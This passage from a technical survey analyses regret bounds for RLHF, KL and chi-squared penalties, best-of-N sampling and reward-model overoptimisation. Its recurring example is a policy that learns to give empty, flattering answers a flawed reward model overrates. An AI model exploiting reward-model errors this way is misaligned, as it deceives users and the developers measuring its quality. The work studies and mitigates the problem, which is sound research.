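$$\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n}\;\text{ if }\;\beta\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\;\text{ otherwise}.$$

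The two rates meet where the regret is about $\beta$. With 100 prompts, 10 responses each, $C^*=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, they meet at roughly 500,000 ratings, ignoring constants and logarithms. Quadrupling the data from there cuts the regret to about 0.025, whereas the slow rate would give 0.05.

The factor $A$ in the slow rate comes from ties. If 100 of 300 equally common responses tie for best, a policy that always gives the same one has a coverage coefficient of 300. The penalised optimum spreads over all 100 even when $\beta$ is tiny, so its coefficient is 3. This low coefficient doesn't reflect how rarely each response is rated, which is still only one rating in 300. The lower bound uses problems of this kind.

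### The comparator also stays near the reference

Even the policy with zero regularised regret has lower true reward than the unpenalised optimum. In the case with A, B and C at $\beta=1$, its true reward is 0.34 below that of always choosing A, and more data cannot reduce this gap.

A smaller $\beta$ brings the target closer to the unpenalised optimum. Let $K=\log(1/q^*)$, where $q^*$ is the reference probability of the best response, assumed equal across prompts. The optimality of $\pi^*_\beta$ implies

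$$\text{plain regret}(\hat\pi)\le\text{regularised regret}(\hat\pi)+\beta K.$$

If the first term is $d/(\beta n)$, the sum is smallest at $\beta=\sqrt{d/(Kn)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{dK/n}$. Reducing $\beta$ in this way as $n$ grows therefore restores the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

For the plug-in guarantee with $e^{1/\beta}$, the trade-off is much worse. To keep the first term small, $\beta$ can fall only about as fast as $1/\log n$, and the guaranteed plain regret then falls like $K/\log n$. Halving this bound would require going from a thousand comparisons to a million. This is a worst-case guarantee, so actual regret may fall faster. Still, a fast rate at a fixed $\beta$ doesn't show that RLHF quickly finds the response with the highest true reward.

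### Learning only which response is best

Some applications use the reward model only to choose the top response and ignore the penalised probabilities. Kang studies the regret of that choice, called temperature-zero regret, which is the plain regret of the plug-in policy. He proves that with comparisons drawn from the reference policy it is at most

$$2\Delta_{\max}N e^{-cn},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, $N$ is a covering number and $c$ depends on the reward family. The number of comparisons needed for a regret of $\varepsilon$ then grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

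An exponential rate is plausible when the best response is better by a clear margin. With two responses, the chance that the worse one wins at least half of $n$ comparisons is at most $e^{-0.12n}$ for a reward gap of 1. For a gap of 0.1, the bound is only $e^{-0.00125n}$, which is still about 0.88 after 100 comparisons. The worst case over all gaps still has the slow rate because the least favourable gap shrinks as $n$ grows.

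Kang excludes small gaps by assuming a *uniform margin*. The best response must beat every alternative by at least some fixed $m>0$, for every reward in the fitted family and almost every prompt. This assumption is much stronger than a margin for the true reward alone. Two rewards that differ by less than $m/2$ everywhere must have the same top response, because a change that small can't overcome the margin. In a linear family whose weights fill a ball or a box, we can move from any reward to any other in steps this small. Every member of the family would then have the same top response, and the developer could pick it without any data.

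The same argument applies to neural rewards that vary continuously as their weights move through a connected set. Kang's conditions exclude the reward families that developers normally train, except where there is nothing to learn, though he calls the conditions minor and realistic. The theorem is informative for families made of separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidate rewards.

Kang's simulation doesn't satisfy the assumption either. It uses a linear Bradley-Terry model with five prompt features and six responses, and he acknowledges that the fitted family includes the zero reward, under which every response ties. To get a true reward with a margin, he scanned random problems until one had a gap of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The 47th did, with a smallest gap of 0.27 and an average of 1.9. Over 200 repetitions with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted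 the decline in regret better than a $1/n$ curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 against 0.66 on a logarithmic scale.

A weaker assumption can explain this result. Suppose only the true reward has a margin $m$, and the comparisons cover every feature. By the finite-sample bound of Zhu and colleagues, the chance that the error is large enough to change any top response is at most about $e^{d-c\gamma^2nm^2}$, where $c$ depends on coverage. This gives an exponential rate for a fixed true reward, even if other rewards in the family have no margin.

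On real prompts, however, the best two answers are often nearly equal in reward. Suppose the gap between them is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, and annotators make $n$ comparisons on each prompt. Prompts with gaps below about $2/\sqrt n$ remain hard to rank correctly and cause almost all the regret. They make up a share of order $1/\sqrt n$, and each has regret of about $1/\sqrt n$, so the average regret falls as about $1/n$, which is faster than in the worst case but much slower than exponential.

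### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

In the flattery example, the KL penalty does not match the possible reward error. A policy that always flatters has a KL divergence of only $\log 10{,}000=9.2$, but its coefficient $\mathcal C$, calculated earlier, is 100.

The *chi-squared divergence* grows in step with the possible error. It is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ under the reference policy, and for the flattering policy it is about 5,000. Suppose the data come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $\mathcal C(\pi)^2=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2]$, as in the bound of Tang and colleagues. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, after removing any shift that depends only on the prompt. Measuring all values from that common level, we have

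$$V_{\hat r}(\pi)-V_r(\pi)\le\mathcal C(\pi)\,\varepsilon\le\frac\beta2\,\mathcal C(\pi)^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The penalty $\frac\beta2\mathcal C(\pi)^2$ therefore turns the estimated value into a pessimistic one, up to a constant that is the same for all policies. If $\hat\pi$ maximises this penalised estimate, its plain regret against any comparator $\pi$ is at most

$$\mathcal C(\pi)\,\varepsilon+\frac\beta2\,\mathcal C(\pi)^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

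With $\beta=\varepsilon/\mathcal C(\pi)$, this bound equals $2\,\mathcal C(\pi)\,\varepsilon$, which does not depend on the trained policy's coverage, as with an explicit confidence set. A KL penalty gives no similar guarantee, because a multiple of the logarithm of the probability ratio cannot offset an error that grows like the square root of that ratio.

The optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty multiplies each reference probability by $\max(0,\hat r-t)/\beta$ for some threshold $t$, which is linear in the reward, while the KL factor is exponential. In the flattery example with $\beta=0.05$, the share of flattering answers is 0.11%, compared with 69% under KL, and it rises only to 0.5% at $\beta=0.01$. The same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same strength for both penalties, but the effect of this error never grows exponentially under the chi-squared penalty.

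Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, put this idea into DPO. They charge for both divergences, which makes the reward equal to

$$r(x,y)=\beta\left[w+\log w\right]+\text{a term that depends only on }x,\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The new loss replaces $\log w$ in the DPO loss with $w+\log w$ and limits the implied reward gap. The logarithm keeps every probability positive. Under the chi-squared penalty alone, low-scoring responses can get zero probability, and no formula could then recover their rewards from the policy.

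Suppose one response keeps its reference probability and another has an implied reward $10\beta$ higher. DPO multiplies the second response's reference probability by 22,000, while the new loss multiplies it by 8.8. Huang and colleagues prove a plain-regret bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ that depends only on the comparator's coverage. The bound requires the policy family to contain the optimum for the combined penalty, and it grows exponentially with the reward range, as Bradley-Terry bounds usually do.

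Zhao, Ji and colleagues reach a different conclusion about chi-squared and similar penalties because they measure regularised regret. By this measure, a plug-in policy needs only about $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ ratings, with no coverage coefficient. The penalty limits how far any error can move the policy, and it also keeps the comparator near the reference. Their simulations with linear rewards and with images of handwritten digits fit this account. With a chi-squared penalty and enough data, regret was similar under different reference policies. With KL, regret continued to differ between reference policies in the linear simulation, and on the images the differences faded only at larger sample sizes. These results do not imply that coverage stops mattering for true reward.

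### Errors with heavy tails

A different problem arises if a few responses have very large errors. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The normaliser $Z(x)$ in the closed-form policy is the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over the reference policy. Heavy-tailed errors make this average infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

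Suppose the true reward is bounded and the chance of an error above $t$ under the reference policy is $1/t^2$. A new policy follows the reference policy but, with probability $1/\sqrt t$, replaces the answer with one whose error exceeds $t$. The estimated reward rises by about $\sqrt t$, while the KL divergence is at most $2\log t/\sqrt t$. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the new policy replaces one answer in a thousand. Its estimated reward rises by about 1,000 for a KL divergence below 0.03, and the true reward hardly changes. As $t$ grows, the estimated reward goes to infinity and the divergence goes to zero.

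Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high estimated reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no gain in true reward. A policy with a small measured divergence may therefore still have exploited the reward model.

Light-tailed errors can be far less harmful. If the error is independent of the true reward under the reference policy, the exponential weight splits into a factor for each:

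$$e^{\hat r/\beta}=e^{r/\beta}\,e^{(\hat r-r)/\beta}.$$

The second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so the trained policy achieves the same true reward as $\pi^*_\beta$. The error only increases the KL divergence. For normal errors with variance $\sigma^2$, this raises the KL penalty by $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, in line with the variance formula.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the flattery example violates it because the overrated answers are also the bad ones. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, so infinite normalisers are probably not the main problem today. A bounded score cannot produce an infinite normaliser, but it can still be high enough on rare answers that they dominate the policy at the $\beta$ a developer uses.

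### DPO and the two-stage method

DPO also has an estimated reward, $\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the identity for regularised regret applies to it unchanged. The two methods take that reward from different families. Nika and colleagues compare them for linear rewards with $d_R$ weights and policies whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, linear in $d_P$ parameters.

If the reward family and the policy family both contain the truth, the method with fewer parameters has an advantage. By the rough formula $d/(\beta n)$, with $\beta=1$ and 100,000 comparisons, a reward model with 100 weights would give a regret of 0.001, while a policy with 10,000 parameters trained by DPO would give 0.1. When the reward family is exactly the one implied by the policy family, both methods return the same policy.

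When only the reward family is wrong, the two-stage method keeps the constant error described earlier, but Nika and colleagues find that DPO's regret still shrinks as $n$ grows if the developer tunes $\beta$.

The earlier reward model that scores responses only by length shows the difference. With unlimited comparisons in the same three-to-one mix, an even reference policy and $\beta=1$, the two-stage policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 29%, 38% and 33%. Its regularised regret is 0.109, compared with 0.082 for the untrained reference policy. DPO with freely adjustable probabilities converges to the best penalised policy and has no regret. With the restricted policy family, DPO can instead be the method that does worse than the reference, as in the example by Gopalan and colleagues.

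A KL penalty also reduces the regret from a slightly misspecified reward family. If the fitted reward is within $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the true one on every response, the variance of its error is at most $\epsilon_{\text{app}}^2$, so the regularised regret is at most $\epsilon_{\text{app}}^2/(2\beta)$. For $\epsilon_{\text{app}}=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, that is 0.005, compared with 0.2 from the linear bound $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$. The fitted reward itself must be this close to the true one. It isn't enough for the family to contain a close approximation, because the MLE may converge to a different reward.

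Cho and Sun measured how added noise affects two methods on synthetic data with seven features. One fits a private reward model and then uses the closed-form policy, and the other is a private version of DPO. The table gives the average regularised regret over 30 trials.

| β | Comparisons | Private reward model | Private DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
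| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.323 | 0.176 |

At $\beta=2$, training with private DPO raised regret to 4.8 times that of the reference policy, while using a private reward model lowered it to 43% of the reference level. With a weaker penalty and only 100 comparisons, the reward model did worse than DPO, as expected when a small $\beta$ amplifies reward error. Private DPO adds noise to the policy's training updates and limits the influence of large ones, so these results do not show which method is better without privacy.

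## What happens as optimisation is increased

A developer can optimise harder against a fixed $\hat r$ by lowering $\beta$, training for longer, or using best-of-N sampling, which needs no training and returns the highest-scoring of $N$ responses from the reference policy. (Here $N$ counts responses, not candidate rewards.) As $N$ grows, the estimated reward of the returned response always rises on average. The true reward often rises at first and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation.

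The usual measure of how far best-of-N moves from the reference policy is a KL divergence that depends only on $N$. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If every response is rare and there are no ties, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and has density $Nu^{N-1}$ under best-of-N. The divergence is then

$$\text{KL}=\mathbb E\big[\log(Nu^{N-1})\big]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

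which is 1.4 for $N=10$ and 5.9 for $N=1{,}000$. Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2=0.69$, while the formula grows without limit. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so it is accurate for long, varied answers and poor for yes-or-no questions.

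### Better responses and larger errors

Suppose the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed, and $\hat r$ adds an independent normal error with the same variance. If $\hat r$ is used to pick the best of 10 responses, the chosen response has an expected true reward 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, and $\hat r$ overestimates it by another 1.09 on average. For the best of 1,000, both figures are 2.29. With errors of this kind, half of the apparent gain is error, but the true reward keeps rising as optimisation increases.

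The true reward declines when the highest scores go mostly to overrated responses. In the earlier flattery example, one response in 10,000 is an empty, flattering answer with a score of 1 and a true reward of 0. Suppose the other responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and $\hat r$ scores them correctly.

| N | Chance of returning flattery | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
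| 1 | 0.01% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The first hundred samples include most of the good responses. Further sampling can improve the best accurately scored response by less than 0.01, but it keeps increasing the chance of drawing one whose estimated reward is too high.

### An experiment with a synthetic truth

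Tracing such a curve for human preferences would take a huge number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and treated its score, which they called the "gold" reward, as the true reward. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of these smaller models, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty.

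Let $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ be the distance from the initial policy, and measure the gain in gold reward from there. Two curves fitted the results:

$$\text{best-of-N: } d\,(a_1-b_1d),\qquad\text{PPO: } d\,(a_2-b_2\log d).$$

Each $a$ (Gao and colleagues write $\alpha$) describes the initial improvement, and each $b$ (their $\beta$) describes the decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a_1/(2b_1)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The PPO curve peaks at $d=e^{a_2/b_2-1}$ and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$. The PPO formula cannot hold near $d=0$, because its slope is infinite there.

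With the number of comparisons fixed, larger reward models gave a higher peak and a slower decline. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For PPO, $a_2$ could be held constant across sizes, so only the decline term changed.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced the decline, but the coefficients followed no clean formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the improvement came from the extra data and not from the extra training steps alone.

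**Policy size.** A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between estimated and gold reward was also similar.

PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Changes to the policy that don't affect the reward can still increase the divergence. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against estimated reward, although PPO reached a higher peak.

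### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The PPO formula fitted the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

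Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and the fitted reward models have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They collected 300 comparisons on each of up to 1,000 prompts, giving between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each fitted model, they ran best-of-$N$ on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $N$.

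For the smallest reward model, $a+b\sqrt{\log n}$ fitted the peak gain with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a formula in $\log n$ and 0.803 for one in $\sqrt n$. The first two fits were too close to distinguish for this model, but $\sqrt{\log n}$ fitted better for the larger models with noiseless labels. Drawing the labels from the Bradley-Terry model changed about a third of them and made the fits slightly worse. The peak gain thus grows slowly as prompts are added, but these results do not cover asking more questions about the same prompts.

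Aouad and colleagues also derive the formula from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $K$, its average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pn)\}}.$$

A standard inequality bounds the policy's average gain by $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t>0$, and minimising over $t$ gives the limit from $K$, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from $n$ holds because $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ responses and nothing is known about the others, so the gain cannot exceed the expected maximum of the suitable responses that annotators compared. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2n}$ responses achieves this bound up to a constant factor.

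With $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit only from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. The formula suggests letting $K$ grow like $\log(pn)$, but nobody knows $p$ for a real reward model. The experiment used new test prompts, so the reward models had to generalise from features of other responses. The model with independent rewards excludes such generalisation, so the good fit is stronger evidence for the formula than for the explanation behind it.

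### The regret of best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take $\hat r$ as given and ask how $N$ affects regret on a single prompt. Let $\varepsilon$ again be the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ under the reference policy and $\mathcal C$ the coverage coefficient of the comparator $\pi$, and let rewards lie between 0 and $R$. If $N$ is at least a multiple of $\mathcal C^2\log(R/\varepsilon)$, the regret is at most a constant times

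$$\frac{R\,\mathcal C^2\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon.$$

The three-term decomposition of regret shows where both parts come from.

1. The comparator's value is underrated by at most $\mathcal C\varepsilon$, by the change-of-measure argument.
2. Best-of-N raises the probability of any response by at most a factor of $N$. The same argument therefore limits the overrating of its returned response to $\sqrt N\varepsilon$, which is at least as large as the first error when $N\ge\mathcal C^2$.
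3. For the optimisation gap, imagine choosing among the same $N$ responses by *rejection sampling*, which accepts each response with a probability proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, up to a cap. This imitates the comparator except on responses that the comparator makes much more likely than the reference policy does. Best-of-N scores at least as high under $\hat r$ as this imitation, so the gap is at most about $R\mathcal C^2\log(R/\varepsilon)/N$.

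Increasing the number of samples $N$ reduces the optimisation gap but allows larger errors. The two terms balance when $N$ is about $(R\mathcal C^2/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and the regret is then of order $(R\mathcal C^2\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. For example, with $R=1$, $\mathcal C^2=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the terms balance at $N=100$, where each is 0.1. At $N=10{,}000$, the error term alone is 1, which is the full range of the reward.

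If $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, eight times as many comparisons halve the balanced bound and double the best $N$. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that every method has a regret of at least $\mathcal C\varepsilon/4$ on some problem, and that methods other than best-of-N can match this bound up to a constant. It halves with only four times as many comparisons. They also prove that best-of-N cannot reach this faster rate in general, because for every $N$ there is a well-covered problem on which its regret is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithms.

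Best-of-N reaches the ideal rate, up to logarithms, under a stronger coverage condition, that the comparator never raises a response's probability by more than a factor $C_\infty$. The chance of failing to imitate the comparator then falls as $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, so about $C_\infty\log(R/\varepsilon)$ samples give a regret of order $\sqrt{C_\infty\log(R/\varepsilon)}\,\varepsilon$. This condition is common when answers are either right or wrong. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, a comparator that keeps only the right answers makes each of them five times as likely, so both $C_\infty$ and $\mathcal C^2$ equal 5.

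### Sampling with built-in pessimism

In best-of-N, a single number controls both the search for good responses and the exposure to errors. Huang, Block and colleagues separate the two in a method they call InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty with weight $\beta$:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the weights $w=\max(0,\hat r-\lambda)/\beta$ average 1 over the sample.
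3. Go through a set of responses from the reference policy, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Once $N$ exceeds about $R/\beta$ times a logarithm, the earlier regret bound for the chi-squared penalty holds up to a constant. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\mathcal C$ then gives the ideal order $\mathcal C\varepsilon$. Increasing $N$ further makes the sample follow the intended policy more closely but doesn't change that policy, so the guarantee never gets worse. Actual performance can still fall if performance at a smaller $N$ happened to be better than the bound.

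In the flattery table, setting $\beta=0.002$ limits the share of flattering answers to 0.8% and gives a true reward of 0.87, however large $N$ becomes. Best-of-100 does slightly better, at 0.88, but only because 100 is the right $N$ for this problem.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics problems with known answers, so the true reward was correctness rather than another model's score. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 samples.

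| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N gave worse answers than the reference policy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. In the other cases the differences were mostly small compared with the reported uncertainty, which is about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 for MATH. Huang, Block and colleagues suggest that best-of-N does well here because each answer is either right or wrong. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, since they used its best $\beta$ but did not tune $N$ for best-of-N.

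### Softened best-of-N

Another way to limit the damage is to choose among the $N$ responses at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. A very small $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large one gives the reference policy. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the KL divergence of this softened version is at most

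$$\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-R/\beta}}.$$

As $N$ grows, the bound approaches $R/\beta$ instead of infinity. With $R=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $N=1{,}000$, the bound is 2.0, compared with 5.9 for ordinary best-of-N. The softened policy approaches the KL-penalised policy $\pi_\beta$, so when $\beta$ is small, flattering answers can still dominate, as they did under the KL penalty.

Their regret bound compares the softened policy with always giving the best response. Let $q^*$ be the reference policy's probability of a truly best response and $\hat q$ its probability of a response with the highest score, which they assume to be $R$. The bound is

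$$\varepsilon_\beta\left(\frac1{\sqrt{\hat q}}+\frac1{\sqrt{q^*}}\right)+2R\sqrt{\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{1/\hat q-1}{N}\right)}+\beta\log\frac1{q^*},$$

where $\varepsilon_\beta^2=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{(\hat r-r)^2/\beta}]$. For large $\beta$, $\varepsilon_\beta$ is close to the root-mean-square error. As $\beta$ falls to zero, it approaches the largest error on any response, and the last term disappears, which gives the bound for ordinary best-of-N.

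Softening therefore replaces the largest error with something closer to an average error, at the price of the last term. With unlimited samples, it lowers the bound if

$$\beta\log\frac1{q^*}\le(\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_\beta)\left(\frac1{\sqrt{\hat q}}+\frac1{\sqrt{q^*}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error. (The printed condition leaves out the square roots that turn squared errors into errors.) A lower upper bound doesn't prove lower regret, however. The first term is also at least as large as the root-mean-square error on the highest-scoring responses. In the flattery example, the bound exceeds 1 for every $\beta$, so it cannot show the benefit that softening clearly has there.

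This bound does not grow with $N$, unlike the bound of Huang, Block and colleagues. The two are compatible because the factor $1/\sqrt{\hat q}$ already covers the worst case of unlimited sampling. When the highest-scoring response is very rare, the bound that depends on $N$ is more informative for moderate $N$.

Aminian and colleagues tested softened best-of-N on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another model to judge success. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large $N$, and softening reduced the decline. With a strong reward model, there was less decline to correct.

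### Choosing when to stop

The simplest remedy is to stop before the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues found that in their PPO experiments a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, but penalised and unpenalised policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold reward. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

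Stopping at the right moment requires some evidence about the true reward, because the estimated reward keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. The formula for the best $N$ contains $\varepsilon$ and $\mathcal C$, which developers rarely know. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rare responses selected when $N$ is large. The developer can instead ask people to judge the responses returned at several values of $N$ or $\beta$, or at several points in training.

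If the true reward follows the best-of-N curve of Gao and colleagues, the choice of $N$ doesn't need to be precise. If the peak is at $N=1{,}000$, choosing 100 loses about 5% of the peak gain, and choosing 10,000 loses about 3%. In the flattery table, by contrast, going from 100 to 10,000 leaves the policy worse than where it started. The average can also follow a smooth curve even when the reward fell much earlier on some prompts.

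Noise in the judgements also affects the choice of when to stop. With 400 judgements of each policy against the reference, the difference between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A real improvement of 2 points then looks like a decline about 29% of the time, so a developer who stops at the first apparent decline will often stop too early.

Picking the setting with the highest measured win rate is again subject to the optimizer's curse. If ten settings are equally good and each has 400 judgements, the highest measured win rate is almost 4 percentage points too high on average. The choice overfits more when the developer tunes many settings on few judgements. For example, a developer might choose between two values of $N$ separately for each prompt, using five direct comparisons per prompt. If the better setting wins 60% of comparisons on average, the majority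 will favour the worse one 32% of the time.

Aouad and colleagues chose $N$ by the gold reward on the same prompts they used to report the peak. This is reasonable for studying how high the peak can be, but a developer without access to the true reward should expect to reach a lower one. Fresh judgements also do not help if they share the bias of the comparisons. If people prefer flattery in both, the measured reward will keep rising while the policy gets worse.

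### Losing good responses during training

Best-of-N always samples from the reference policy, so responses that are common under that policy remain easy to find. During training, each update changes the policy that produces the next responses, so responses that were once common can become rare. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can make even the best responses extremely rare when the reward is exact, an effect called *coverage collapse*.

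It can happen in REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, which moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score $\theta_y$ and the policy is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. The update to each score is then proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-V_r(\pi)\big].$$

A response's probability rises quickly if the response is already common and better than average. The best response can therefore become less likely relative to one that is slightly worse but more common.

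Suppose the reference policy produces response A, which has a reward of 1, with probability 17%, and response B, which has a reward of 0.9, with probability 50%. The remaining 33% is divided evenly among 1,000 responses with a reward of 0. Following the exact gradient in very small steps raises the expected reward from 0.62 to 0.90, while the probability of A falls to about 0.4%. That probability eventually recovers, but slowly, because the updates to A are proportional to it. Best-of-25 sampling from the reference policy would have found A 99% of the time.

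Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss can be much greater. For any sufficiently small target regret $\Delta$, they construct a problem in which the initial policy gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. Before REINFORCE reaches the target and stays there, that probability falls to about $e^{-c/\sqrt\Delta}$ for some constant $c$, and the number of steps needed grows in inverse proportion to it. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate score for each response, so neither sampling noise nor a limited policy family causes the fall. The proof also covers training with a KL penalty to the initial policy. A penalty weak enough to allow a regret of $\Delta$ starts to restore the best response's probability only after most of it has been lost. The example shows that coverage can collapse, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

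One proposal is to use a strong KL penalty but repeatedly reset the reference policy to the latest trained one. Each round then makes a small, easy improvement, and over many rounds the policy can still reach the optimum. For policies with fixed features, several methods of this kind provably need a number of samples and steps governed by the initial policy's coverage.

Their theorem assumes an exact reward, but it suggests problems when the reward is estimated. A policy stopped early to avoid overoptimisation may be at a stage where it has almost stopped producing the best responses. Its reward may be flat because training is slow, not because the policy is near the optimum or $\hat r$ is wrong. The regret bounds for best penalised policies do not cover such a policy unless they include its optimisation gap.

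Resetting the reference also removes the fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original data. This is an advantage with an exact reward. With an estimated reward, successful training eventually reaches the plug-in policy, which favours responses whose reward $\hat r$ badly overestimates. Resets can therefore fix slow optimisation while making overoptimisation worse.

### How much of the decline is due to finite data

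Finite data can by itself cause true reward to decline if some responses are measured much less precisely than others. In the earlier example with one well-measured good option and 99 worthless ones rated once each, the plug-in policy almost never picks the good option. With only one worthless option, it would pick the good one 84% of the time. Adding worthless options therefore lowers the true reward, even though the ratings are unbiased. A hundred ratings of each option would remove the decline.

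However, a finite sample doesn't have to cause a decline. If $\hat r$ is the posterior mean under a correct prior, the optimizer's curse disappears and the chosen policy is worth its estimated reward on average, which Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. Allowing a larger KL divergence can then never reduce the average true reward of the optimised policy. The gain levels off once the data have no more useful information to add, so their theory predicts a plateau rather than the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The decline requires a reward model whose scores are less conservative than the posterior mean, or one that is wrong in other ways.

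Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. The fall was smaller when the reward model was trained on more comparisons, so finite data explain at least part of it. Because the labels contained no random noise, the sampling error came mainly from limited coverage of prompts and responses. But the reward models were also smaller than the gold model, and many probably couldn't represent it exactly. With the same data, the gold reward fell less when the reward model was larger, either because larger models could come closer to the gold reward or because they learned more from each comparison. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

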